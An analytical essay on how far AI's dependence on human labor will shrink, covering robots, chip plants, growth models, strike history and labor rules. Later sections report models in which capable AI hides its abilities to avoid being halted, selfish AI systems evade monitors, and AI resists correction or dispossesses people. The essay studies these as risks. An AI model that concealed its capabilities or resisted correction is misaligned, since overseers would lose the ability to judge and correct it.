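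Cotra agrees that specialized machines came first, but expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks. She points out that programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but conversation, essay writing and coding all followed at around the same time, once developers trained models on a very broad range of material. She thinks robots trained on enough different physical tasks will similarly learn to mine, build and repair. The comparison is weakened by a difference in training data, because an enormous amount of text already existed, whereas somebody has to record how a technician frees a stuck valve.

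Lee treats humanoid robots as an early sign of whether people will remain essential. If robotics advances quickly over the next few years but manufacturers make very few humanoids, he'll conclude that people still have an essential role. If cheap, reliable humanoids become common, he'll think he was wrong, even if their hands are poor, because owners could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would also count specialized machines as evidence against an essential human role if they took over more of the AI production chain. She says she would expect robots later if the AI that controls them stagnated.

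### Know-how that nobody has written down

To run Taiwan's chip plants without human workers, AI systems would need those workers' unwritten know-how, and Lee doubts the systems would have it. Cotra expects firms to train AI on that knowledge, but she also thinks AI might learn well enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Trial and error is slow in a chip plant because each wafer takes about three months. An AI system that had to wait for finished chips would get about four results a year from each line of experiments. It could run many experiments at once and measure wafers partway through, as engineers already do, but every ruined batch would cost the owner money. Training on the workers' knowledge looks easier while the workers are still there. An owner could record what a technician saw, what she changed and whether the fault went away.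 Lee grants that some AI system may collect all this before it is needed.

Cotra first expects AI to get much better at learning. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she says AI systems may be able to keep AI research going without people, even if badly, within the next couple of years. She thinks they could become more important to the research than people a couple of years after that, and that people would be slowing it down within another year. The resulting systems might learn to make chips or operate robots from a small fraction of the data that today's systems need. Her ten-year forecast for factories and mines therefore depends heavily on her forecast about software. If the software forecast proved too optimistic, companies would have to gather the know-how plant by plant.

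### When automation pays for itself

Lee also asks whether automating a chip plant would earn enough to be worth the trouble. The owner would save a few thousand salaries, but the plant might not run much faster, since machines probably do most of the routine work already.

Collier and Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants to meet the demand for AI chips. Collier noted that plans to make chips in America face a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he wasn't sure that automating physical work would make them easier to build, because the main constraint might be the expertise of Taiwanese engineers.

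A hypothetical example shows why growth matters so much. Suppose a plant employs 200 people at $60,000 a year each, and developing machines that could do all their work would cost $100 million. The owner would save $12 million a year and recover the investment in a little over eight years, which is too long for many owners. But if the owner wants to produce twenty times as much and would otherwise need 4,000 workers, the same project saves $240 million a year and pays for itself in five months.

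That result assumes that the whole $100 million is spent on design and software, which the owner can copy to every new plant for free, and that all twenty plants exist from the start. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Invented case | Cost of automation | Yearly saving | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | $100 million | $12 million | 8 years 4 months |
| Twenty plants at once, free copying | $100 million | $240 million | 5 months |
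| One plant, with output doubling every year, free copying | $100 million | $12 million, then $24 million, $48 million and so on | 3 years 2 months |
| Twenty plants at once, with $60 million for design and $40 million of machines in each plant | $860 million | $240 million | 3 years 7 months |

Growth helps less when every plant needs its own expensive machines. If the owner had to spend the full $100 million on machines at each site, automation would take over eight years to pay off, however many plants there were. But the example probably understates the cost of relying on people. If the job takes years to learn, the owner might not find another 3,800 suitable workers at $60,000, or at any wage.

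The same arithmetic applies to the last one percent. Suppose two of the 200 workers remain to handle unusual problems, that together they cost $120,000 a year, and that automating their work would take another $5 million. The owner of one plant would need almost 42 years to recover the money. An owner with twenty plants would need 25 months, and one with a hundred plants would need five months, again if copying were free. Growth can therefore make it profitable to replace workers whom a sensible owner would otherwise have kept forever.

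Economic growth does less to encourage automation among suppliers far up the chain. Collier asked Cotra about the thousands of components that chipmaking and power generation depend on, whose makers may have less reason to automate. For example, if a company had eight employees making a special valve and their wages came to $480,000 a year, a $10 million automation project would take more than twenty years to pay off. Even in a booming economy, a project designed for valves would be no use to a company that makes seals.

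A general-purpose robot would avoid this problem. If a $100,000 robot could learn any of these jobs without special engineering, and it replaced a worker who earned $60,000 a year, the valve maker would recover its money in 20 months without selling any more valves. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is therefore about robots that don't yet exist. Without them, each odd job needs its own automation project, and somebody has to decide that the project is worth doing.

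### If factories could build more factories

Some researchers think the whole economy could grow twentyfold within about a decade of full automation, though that much growth sounds fanciful for an industry that makes physical things. They call this growth an industrial explosion and usually describe it in stages.

At first AI can do all the thinking, but robots are still clumsy, so AI systems direct people through cameras and earpieces, as in the society that Cotra and Lee discuss. People who have lost office jobs join the manual workers. A rough guess is that better instructions could double what the average worker produces, better management could triple what a firm gets from its workers, and the number of manual workers could double. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The guess looks generous for heavy industry, where many steelworks and chemical plants already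 run day and night, and better advice to the operator won't make a furnace melt metal faster.

Lee thinks a society run this way would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He believes it would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

In the next stage, robots replace human manual workers and start building more robots, along with the factories and power stations that the robots need. A whole network of factories copies itself, rather than any single robot. Today's factories already make parts for other factories, but the robot network could expand without waiting for new workers to grow up. The number of robots could then double about once a year. Eventually AI might design tiny machines that multiply as fast as insects or bacteria. Cotra thinks that very intelligent systems could go almost straight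 to such machines, while Lee thinks it plausible that the machines would take decades to develop.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Binder, works out the yearly doubling from US government tables that record what each industry buys from the others. A version with only one product shows the principle. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and energy and requires *b* dollars of equipment, and that a fraction *d* of the equipment wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, all the remaining output becomes new equipment, and the economy grows at the rate

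g = (1 − a)/b − d

For example, if a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and d is 0.1, the economy grows at a rate of 0.73 a year and doubles in about 11 months. Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries at once, because industries such as steel and machinery need each other's products.

Real economies grow far more slowly, partly because a factory that nobody can staff is not worth building. According to Binder, people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The table gives his results when robots run the factories around the clock, except for realistic maintenance breaks. Each row adds one complication to those above it.

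| Complication added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labor costs nothing) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computing power | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder also tried making robots and computing ten times as expensive. Without the complications in the last three rows, the economy then took about 18 months to double. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that it could double in four to eight months if firms adapted their methods to robots.

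These changes would take time, even after full automation. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He thinks factories might employ more people during the boom, because investors would be desperate for machines and construction workers.

He also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before firms needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could help with the last. By then somebody would probably have automated it. The payback example supports this, since automating the last task would be worth far more in an economy twenty times as large. But he assumes that people can switch tasks. A former cashier can carry parts to a machine after a day's training, but can't take over from a crystal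 grower. If the unautomated tasks take years to learn, growth could stall much earlier.

### What the growth calculation takes for granted

Binder's calculation assumes that AI can do every kind of human mental work at a competitive price and that robots can do all the physical work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges this assumption and says that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. The paper adds that this prediction may be right but is a claim about technology rather than economics. Lee predicts that full automation won't happen in the next twenty years. The calculation can't show that he is wrong, because it assumes full automation, but it does show that if he is wrong, the remaining human jobs may not last long.

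A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is, which seems fair.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production might hold back the rest of the economy because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend much more on them. He acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck within one of his larger categories.

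The objection is serious because the tables measure industries in dollars. High-purity quartz costs very little compared with the chips that depend on it, so a quartz mine would barely show up in a table of the whole economy. The tables also don't record how long it takes to train workers. A small industry whose skills take years to learn can therefore look easy to expand, and the AI production chain contains several such industries.

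Raw materials seem less likely to stop growth, though they could slow it. Binder finds that the economy would largely exhaust its oil by the time it had grown fourfold. Running it on solar power would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to about 18, not counting other complications. That estimate assumed four hours of battery storage, which he later agreed wasn't enough. New mines can also take well over a decade to get from discovery to production, with most of that time spent on exploration and studies.

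Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since people don't need a new car every other day. Others answered that states could keep buying weapons, or that whoever controlled the machines might want to remake the world. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind their rivals. AI developers have so far wanted all the chips they could get. But an owner who spends $100 million on automation because they expect output to grow twentyfold needs customers for nineteen more plants. If growth stops at the third plant, the automation takes almost three years to pay for itself instead of five months, and the two workers who handle unusual cases probably keep their jobs.

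### How completely the lead would dissolve

There is a strong case that people will gradually give up much of their leverage over AI through ordinary business. Even Lee expects firms to automate nearly all of most jobs without being coerced.

The case that AI's dependence on human labor will disappear entirely, as the word "self-dissolving" implies, is weaker. In a slow-growing industry, profit gives owners little reason to replace the last few workers, whose wages are a tiny expense. Removing them would take either very fast growth or robots cheap and durable enough to do odd jobs without special engineering, and nobody has yet shown that such robots are close. Fast growth and good robots would probably come together, since good robots would make fast growth possible, which would pay for better ones.

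However, people could lose their leverage while they still had their jobs. In the same post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can barely keep an industry going alone, and "supremacy" for the point at which the industry would produce more without people. An owner who cares about profit has a reason to keep people until something like supremacy, but people lose the power to stop production altogether at adequacy, which could come years earlier. For example, a mine might employ a woman to clear blockages because she does it faster than the robot, but carry on at half speed if she refused.

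Lee's argument about repair costs is therefore less reassuring than it appears. Robots that break down every week are a bad purchase for a mine owner, but AI systems that had lost their human workers might accept them if a few were enough. The robots would already have to be at the mine, though, and a firm that found people cheaper might never have ordered any.

Over the next decade, profit is likely to reduce AI's dependence on people a great deal, but it may leave them some scattered, skilled or merely inconvenient work. "Self-shrinking" is therefore a safer description of that dependence than "self-dissolving". How much the few remaining workers could demand is a separate question. "Self-dissolving" would become accurate if companies began selling a general-purpose robot that ran for a year between repairs and cost less than the people it replaced.

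## How much leverage remains as fewer people are needed

A power company that automates most of its work may need twenty people instead of two thousand. If nobody else can do their work, those twenty can shut down the power station as surely as the two thousand could, and with less organizing. But twenty people are also easier to bribe, threaten or replace. Human leverage over AI might therefore shrink with every job that firms automate, or it might last until the final few jobs are automated and then vanish.

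### When every step is essential

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a series of tasks, any of which can ruin the product. Kremer measures a worker's quality at a task by the share of the product's value that survives it, and multiplies these shares together.

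Suppose making a server takes five tasks, and the server is worth $1,000 if all are done perfectly. If each worker preserves 95 percent of the value, the server is worth 0.95⁵ × $1,000, or about $774. If one worker walks out and nobody else can do the job, that worker's 0.95 becomes zero, and so does the value of the server. Extra people can't make up for the loss, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

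Automating the other tasks makes the remaining worker more valuable. If four workers each preserve 80 percent of the value, a fifth who improves from 50 to 100 percent adds about $205 to the server's value. If machines take over those four tasks and preserve 99 percent at each, the same improvement adds $480. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason. People also have more time for the tasks that machines haven't taken.

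Some such tasks might survive for decades. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from production helps automate more of it. In this model, even where full automation eventually comes, the share of tasks that people do falls slowly in the long run, following a power law. For example, the share might halve each time the number of years doubles, from 10 percent after ten years to 5 percent after twenty and 2.5 percent after forty.

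But owners may automate even tasks that people do better than AI. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also assume that every step is necessary, but they find that a firm may give AI such a task if AI already does the steps around it. Suppose a person would do the step for $4 and AI for $5, but each handover between AI and a person costs $1. Using a person requires two handovers, which brings the total to $6, so the firm uses AI. Demirer and colleagues also found that, in existing automation, AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighboring ones. A single human step between automated ones may therefore be unusually likely to be automated.

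Kremer developed his formula to explain wages and the gap between rich and poor countries, so it leaves out ways to get around a strike. A data center with six months of spare parts can outlast a short strike, and engineers can sometimes redesign a product so that a task is no longer needed, as Nvidia did by removing cables from its server trays.

### Few enough to bribe

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra worried about the point at which AI would need only thousands or hundreds of people, because a few of them might cooperate willingly or under threat. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions today. Paying people $1 million each would cost $1 billion for a thousand people and $10 trillion for ten million.

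The cost of buying cooperation also depends on whether the workers can replace one another. Suppose AI depends on a workforce of 100 people, and each has a 90 percent chance of accepting a bribe, regardless of what the others do. If each has a different essential skill, all 100 must accept, and the chance of that is about 1 in 38,000. If all 100 have the same skill and any ten of them could do the work, the bribes would almost certainly succeed. So a small workforce with many rare skills may be harder to corrupt than a much larger one in which everyone does the same job.

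Forcing people to do the remaining work would also be harder if it were as scattered as Lee expects, because whoever tried would have to reach every site. But the workers would have just as much trouble organizing a strike.

### The air traffic controllers' strike

In 1981 American air traffic controllers did work that looked essential and required long training. Airlines ran about 14,000 commercial flights a day, and the controllers' union, PATCO, expected grounded planes to strengthen its position, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, an article about the strike. PATCO's members had rejected a tentative contract that would have raised wages by up to 11 percent.

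They walked out on 3 August. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return or lose their jobs, because federal employees had no right to strike. He then dismissed about 11,400 of them, and 440 eventually got their jobs back on appeal, according to the aviation magazine Airways, which draws on a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency estimated that the strike initially grounded about 35 percent of flights.

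ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports that officials and airlines had drawn up detailed plans long before the air traffic controllers' strike, and that traffic was back to 75 percent of normal within two days. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers ran the FAA's system. Together they were about a third as many as the 17,272 controllers employed before the strike.

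The National Transportation Safety Board investigated that August and September, visiting 45 facilities and interviewing about 220 controllers and supervisors. According to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, capacity ranged from 75 to 83 percent of the airlines' pre-strike schedule, and the FAA had achieved this without compromising any basic procedures. The finding covers only the first two months, when supervisors could perhaps tolerate hours they couldn't have worked for years.

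Permanent replacements took longer. The FAA trained 1,800 controllers a year and planned to triple that, according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*. Even at the higher rate, training as many people as Reagan had dismissed would have taken more than two years. Plenty of people applied, including 1,763 in New York City within five hours.

The strike doesn't refute Kremer, because air traffic control remained essential throughout, but the strikers weren't the only people who could do it. PATCO thought the strike could work if every member took part, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. But even a complete walkout would have left the supervisors and a pool of 10,000 military controllers to do the work.

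The strike supports Cotra's concern that a minority can be enough, though the government hardly needed bribes or threats to find replacements. It had willing people, time to plan and the option of running fewer flights. Someone who wanted to keep AI running through a strike could prepare in much the same way, by storing robots and listing the data centers to shut down first.

### What each side gains from a deal

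The FAA could still provide at least three-quarters of its normal capacity without the strikers, so the strike reduced capacity by no more than a quarter. Mohseni models human leverage over AI similarly. AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could still produce if people supplied nothing, ranging from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence).

In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People receive a share x and AI keeps 1 − x. Two amounts determine whether a deal can work:

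- r is the share people need to be as well off as before AI existed.
- u is the share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure going.

When people receive a share x of the resources, AI has 1 − x left. If x is at least u, AI produces K for each unit it has, for a total of K(1 − x). If x is less than u, it produces only a fraction θ of that total. Mohseni first considers an AI that does not care about people and gives them resources only to pay for what they supply.

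Without people, such an AI would keep all the resources and produce Kθ. It does better with a deal only if K(1 − x) is greater than Kθ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. People do better than before AI only if x is greater than r, and they keep working only if x is at least u. A share that meets all these conditions exists only if

θ < 1 − max(r, u)

The AI's capability, K, cancels out. A more capable AI gains more from working with people, but it also produces more without them.

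To calculate r, Mohseni models human well-being as 1 − e^(−mx), where m is how many times as productive AI makes the resources people hold. Before AI, people held all resources (x = 1) and m was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, people reach the same level when mx = 1, so r = 1/m. The table gives the resulting limits, assuming that u is smaller than r.

| Productivity of resources in human hands | Share people need (r) | Exchange can work only if independence is below |
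|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three times as high | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Ten times as high | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Exchange can thus stop protecting people well before AI is fully independent. Suppose resources become ten times as productive, but AI could produce 95 percent of its output alone. AI would then give people at most 5 percent of the resources. By the model's measure of well-being, this would leave them about 38 percent worse off than before AI, even though they would still have jobs and labor to withhold.

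The formula for well-being was chosen for convenience, so the numbers in the table are illustrations. The inequality doesn't depend on that formula, but it does rely on the assumption that people and AI want the same resources, so that whatever one side gets, the other loses.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. How the two sides split the gains depends on their bargaining power (advantages such as patience and speed) and on what each would have if cooperation broke down. For example, AI might depend on people completely but have almost all the bargaining power, while people would lose half their previous well-being in a breakdown. AI could then offer them barely more than the half they would keep, provided this is enough to keep them working.

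Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. The condition held in 62.3 percent of them, but exchange alone left people better off than before AI in only 36.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for each assumption, so they don't measure how likely either outcome is. In a separate example, AI steadily became more independent and stronger at bargaining, and exchange stopped protecting people when independence reached about 0.34, roughly half the limit of 0.67.

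Competition between AI systems for human help would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ. The same ceiling applies to the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it would concentrate on what it does best. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something, and that they must add more than r to stay as well off as before.

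### Counting tasks and counting substitutes

Independence differs from the fraction of tasks that machines already do. Combining Mohseni's measure with Kremer's formula, which neither of them does, shows why. Suppose AI production takes 100 tasks, and machines do the automated ones and people do the rest, all perfectly. The table gives the output that would remain if everyone stopped working.

| Tasks people still do | If machines could do each at 90 percent quality | If machines could not do one of them at all |
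|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0% |
| 7 | 48% | 0% |
| 6 | 53% | 0% |
| 2 | 81% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If passable substitutes exist for every task, leverage shrinks a little with each task automated. If AI had doubled the productivity of human resources, the limit of 0.5 would fall between seven and six remaining tasks. People would still be doing 6 percent of the work when exchange could no longer keep them as well off as before. But if machines can't do one of the tasks at all, people keep their full leverage until that task is automated, then lose it all at once.

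The AI production chain probably contains both kinds of task. If the porters leave, a clumsy robot can still carry boxes slowly, but an untrained robot can't draw a silicon crystal.

Workers' leverage also depends on how long they stay away. A data center might run normally for a day without anyone, run at 90 percent after a month, and fail within a year, so no single number can describe how independent it is of human labor. Workers who can afford to hold out for a year have more leverage than those who need next week's wages.

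### Threats and goodwill

People might be able to hurt AI even after it stopped needing them. Mohseni uses γ for the fraction of its full output that AI would lose if bargaining failed and people fought back. This threat can make up for AI's lost dependence on people. With the threat included, AI prefers a deal that leaves people better off than before when r and u are both below 1 − θ + γ.

Once AI is fully independent, the share of its output that people can destroy (γ) must be greater than the share of resources they need (r). If they need a tenth of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of AI's output. This gets harder as AI grows. An army that could destroy 20 units of output would threaten a fifth of the total if AI produced 100 units, but only a fiftieth if it produced 1,000. Threats might keep such an AI cooperative for a while, but they would also give it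 a reason to get rid of people.

The alternative is an AI that cares about people. Mohseni measures this by the weight, between 0 and 1, that AI gives to human well-being compared with its own goal. If the AI is fully independent and people need a tenth of the resources, the weight must be at least 0.61 when K is 10, 0.94 when K is 100 and 0.99 when K is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but they approach 1 because Mohseni assumes that AI's goals are insatiable, so the value of extra resources to AI keeps growing relative to their value to people. If AI's goals are limited, or if people's needs shrink as fast as AI's abilities grow, the required weight does not approach 1.

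Goodwill can also disappear as AI systems copy and replace one another. Suppose caring systems leave people 10 percent of their resources and selfish ones leave nothing, so selfish systems have more to grow with. If monitors catch half the selfish systems and take 30 percent of each one's resources, the average penalty is 15 percent, which is more than selfish systems gain by leaving people nothing. If monitors catch only 30 percent, the average penalty falls to 9 percent and selfish systems spread. This assumes that AI systems multiply according to the resources they keep. Today, companies decide which models to copy, largely according to what customers will buy.

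### Promises from a stronger party

People might see their leverage shrinking and decide to stop AI's development while they still could. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. In the first, people make a deal with an AI that still depends on them. They can then halt the transition and keep that deal, or let AI become more capable and independent and bargain again in the second period from a weaker position.

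People halt automation if they expect a worse deal later, even if a more capable AI could make both sides richer. An AI could promise them a good share later, but they have no reason to believe the promise unless something will enforce it. An enforceable commitment would solve this, but it would have to keep binding an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides would also have to bargain over its terms, and people would get better terms while AI still needed them.

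AI that gives moderate weight to people's well-being can make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, if the weight is zero, people halt in 65 percent of the later situations even though both sides could have done better. If the weight is 0.8, the figure rises to 86 percent, because the first deal is then so good that people don't want to risk losing it. These wasteful halts disappear only when the weight passes about 0.995.

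People would also have to know when to halt, and a capable AI might hide its abilities if it expected people to stop it for having them. Mohseni finds that both caring and selfish systems would hide their abilities if doing so has little downside for them and highly capable systems aren't too common. People could then learn little about an AI's abilities from a reassuring test result, and catching an AI hiding them wouldn't show that it was hostile.

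This part of the model assumes that humanity decides as one whether to continue. That overstates how easily people could stop, because each mine owner or chipmaker decides only about its own plant and would lose business to competitors if it halted alone. People could therefore continue the transition even if together they had the power to stop it and a good reason to do so.

### Whose leverage lasts longest

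Identical suppliers undercut one another, as Mohseni's model implies and as air traffic controllers found when the FAA used their supervisors instead. The people who keep their leverage are those who control something AI can't get elsewhere, such as a rare skill or a supply of chips. They might be a small group with no particular wish to share their gains.

In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. This elite stays at least as well off as before AI until independence reaches about 0.92, even if AI doesn't care about the elite at all. To stay as well off, the rest of the population needs AI to care about them a great deal, with a weight of 0.81, when independence is only 0.5.

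The gap comes largely from Mohseni's assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and suffers more if bargaining fails. If everyone else matched the elite on both, they would need no goodwill from AI at an independence of 0.5. The assumptions seem realistic for a chip company and its cleaners, but less so for the company and a union of its process engineers.

People could therefore be better off on average while most of them were worse off. Mohseni compares this to states that get their revenue from sources other than taxes, such as oil, and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. If a few companies kept leverage over AI because they owned the last indispensable plants, other people would depend on those companies' goodwill, and the companies would still have a commercial reason to automate the plants.

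### Treating AI as a bargaining party

Mohseni's model requires that people and AI can want different things, and that the outcome depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. It doesn't require AI systems to negotiate over land and energy, which today's systems don't do, and it involves no claim about what they feel or think. For systems that only follow their owners' instructions, Mohseni treats the people who control AI as the other party. The weight on human well-being then measures how much those people care about everyone else.

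That second reading fits the present better. Samsung's workers threatened to strike against a company that sells memory chips to AI firms, and a company can come to depend less on its workers in the way Mohseni describes. But the owners of AI are also human, and they might want other people's votes, company or approval even if they no longer needed their labor. The model leaves these out unless they count as things people supply.

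Treating all AI systems as one party is harder to defend. Rival companies own them, and a chip plant that can run without workers doesn't reduce a data center's need for them. A single measure of independence could therefore miss a great deal of leverage that people still have at one stage of the supply chain. Mohseni allows for competing systems and different groups of people, but not for a supply chain in which separate owners depend on one another.

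### New work for people

Automation has often created jobs as well as removing them. According to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) summarizes, demand for labor falls when machines take over existing tasks and rises again when new tasks appear in which people have an advantage. Mohseni accepts that if such tasks keep appearing, AI's dependence on people need not end.

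A single new task could restore a lot of leverage. If the table of 100 tasks gained an essential one that only people could do, output without them would fall to zero, even if machines did everything else. Something like this may already have happened in Rio Tinto's railway control room, where a few people now do work that didn't exist when drivers ran every train.

But most new jobs wouldn't preserve workers' leverage. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people, an argument that Mohseni also cites. This may well keep nurses and performers in work, but no AI system would stop if they went on strike. To preserve leverage, new tasks would have to arise in the AI production chain itself, and people would have to stay better at them than AI. An AI that could learn any job from a few examples might take over a new task almost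 as soon as someone invented it.

The direction of innovation isn't fixed, either. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning that innovation can lean too far toward replacing people, which can hold down both wages and productivity growth. A firm has a reason to create new tasks for people if those tasks make money, but no reason to create them just to preserve human leverage.

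### Whether an independent AI would harm people

People might not need much leverage over an AI that had no reason to hurt them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving some AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that they could pursue their goals openly instead of by deception. In the comments, he argues that as people become less important to the economy, it becomes easier for AI to harm them but also "less important to do so."

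He compares people in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who rarely get in anyone's way, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might have a reason to fight them.

Barnett considers the objection that people might be treated like wild animals, which humans kill without ill will when they clear a forest. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment. People can negotiate, trade and make agreements, which animals can't. AI systems may adopt norms that protect weaker parties, because each of them could one day be weaker than its successors. And people might enhance their abilities enough to keep a place in an AI economy. He expects that even in less than ideal cases people could retire comfortably, because AI would create so much wealth.

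Steven Byrnes, who replied to him, doubts the norms would hold. Most people follow norms partly because they care what others think, and they punish the few who don't. In a population of AI systems without that motive, Byrnes argues, only enforcement would protect anyone, and the enforcers would be just as selfish. The systems might agree to take what people own, and the risk would fall as they grew stronger.

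Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. Even without leverage, people would keep what they had if AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Noah Smith is otherwise optimistic but makes an exception for this case, because letting people starve could be profitable if energy can be turned into more computing power. The hunter-gatherer comparison also gives reason for concern, since farmers and states wanted hunter-gatherers' land and took most of it.

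American horses are a closer parallel in one respect, since people kept them for their work. Mohseni notes that most of the country's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though nobody had anything against them. Unlike horses, people can own property, sign contracts and vote, and Barnett could fairly point to that difference. But those rights, like a legislature's powers over AI, would depend on whoever enforced them.

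People may also care about more than their standard of living. Mohseni finds that people who value being able to correct AI when it goes wrong need it to care about them to some degree, even if its goals are limited and it could easily keep them comfortable. The better their corrections work, the more an AI with its own goals has to lose by accepting them. An AI that left people alone could give them the retirement Barnett describes, but they would have no way to make it change the terms if they later disliked them.

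## What slows the loss of leverage, and what could slow it further

Several American contracts and laws already limit how far firms can replace people with machines. Unions and legislators wrote them to protect jobs or public safety, so they protect human leverage over AI only by accident. Some have lapsed, and the best known will expire in 2030.

### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, then agreed to a six-year contract that raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour. Automation was the most contentious issue, according to Fortune (2025), and nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract. It covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

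The *Master Contract* between the union and USMX, the employers' alliance, forbids fully automated terminals and cargo equipment until 30 September 2030. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal could perhaps comply by keeping a single employee. Other, stricter clauses forbid employers to load or unload ships with remotely operated cranes and require at least one operator for each new yard crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

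An employer must notify the union before buying new technology, and the two sides then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator. The union can therefore delay a machine by about seven months, plus the time a hearing takes, but it can't veto one that the contract allows.

An employer that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is the basic pay of about 32 full-time workers at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so a large terminal might save money by paying the fine. The union can also stop work if an employer refuses to admit a violation, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

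The contract preserves the dockworkers' power to close ports, but that gives them only a little leverage over AI. Transformers and cooling equipment for data centers often come by sea, but chips are light and valuable enough to send by air. Pacific coast ports, which handle much of the trade with Asia, are under a separate contract that has let employers automate since 2008. A dock strike might not affect a data center that is already running until it needed a large spare part.

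### A driver in the driverless truck

California did not allow driverless trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more until 28 April 2026. Under the new rules, a company must test its trucks with a safety driver, then without one, and cover 500,000 miles in each phase. It must also document why its hardware, software and operations are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A long-distance truck covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 50 could drive the required million miles in about ten weeks, though permit reviews would take longer.

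The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, sued in August. They say the rules could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed drivers and a similar number of self-employed ones, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. Their legal argument rests on California's requirement for an economic study of any rule that would cost or benefit the state by more than $50 million in a year. The union's lawyer puts the cost of these rules at over $280 million in the first year (Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026)). If the union wins on that point, the agency could carry out the study and readopt the same rules.

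Politics may matter more than the lawsuit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have kept large driverless trucks off California's roads (Safety+Health, *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*). His term ends in January 2027, and Xavier Becerra, whom Engadget described before the election as his likely successor, has written that "Trucks still need drivers."

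In 2024 the Kentucky Legislature required a human driver in any autonomous truck weighing more than 62,000 pounds, but only until 31 July 2026. The bill's sponsor told Government Technology that the state would have two years to study the issue and could extend the requirement. A 2025 bill proposed extending it to 2031, but the statute still had the original date in May 2026. Unless legislators changed the date after that, the requirement has lapsed.

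Companies can easily avoid state rules while they are developing autonomous trucks. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that many California companies tested their trucks in states such as Texas. California's ban kept drivers at work there for a few more years, and some of them presumably carried concrete and transformers to AI building sites, but the trucks kept improving elsewhere.

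### Operators whom the law requires

Nuclear power stations supply a growing share of the electricity AI companies contract to buy, and American law requires people to do some of the work in them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a station with one operating reactor to have at least four licensed operators on every shift. The rule protects the public from accidents and has no expiry date.

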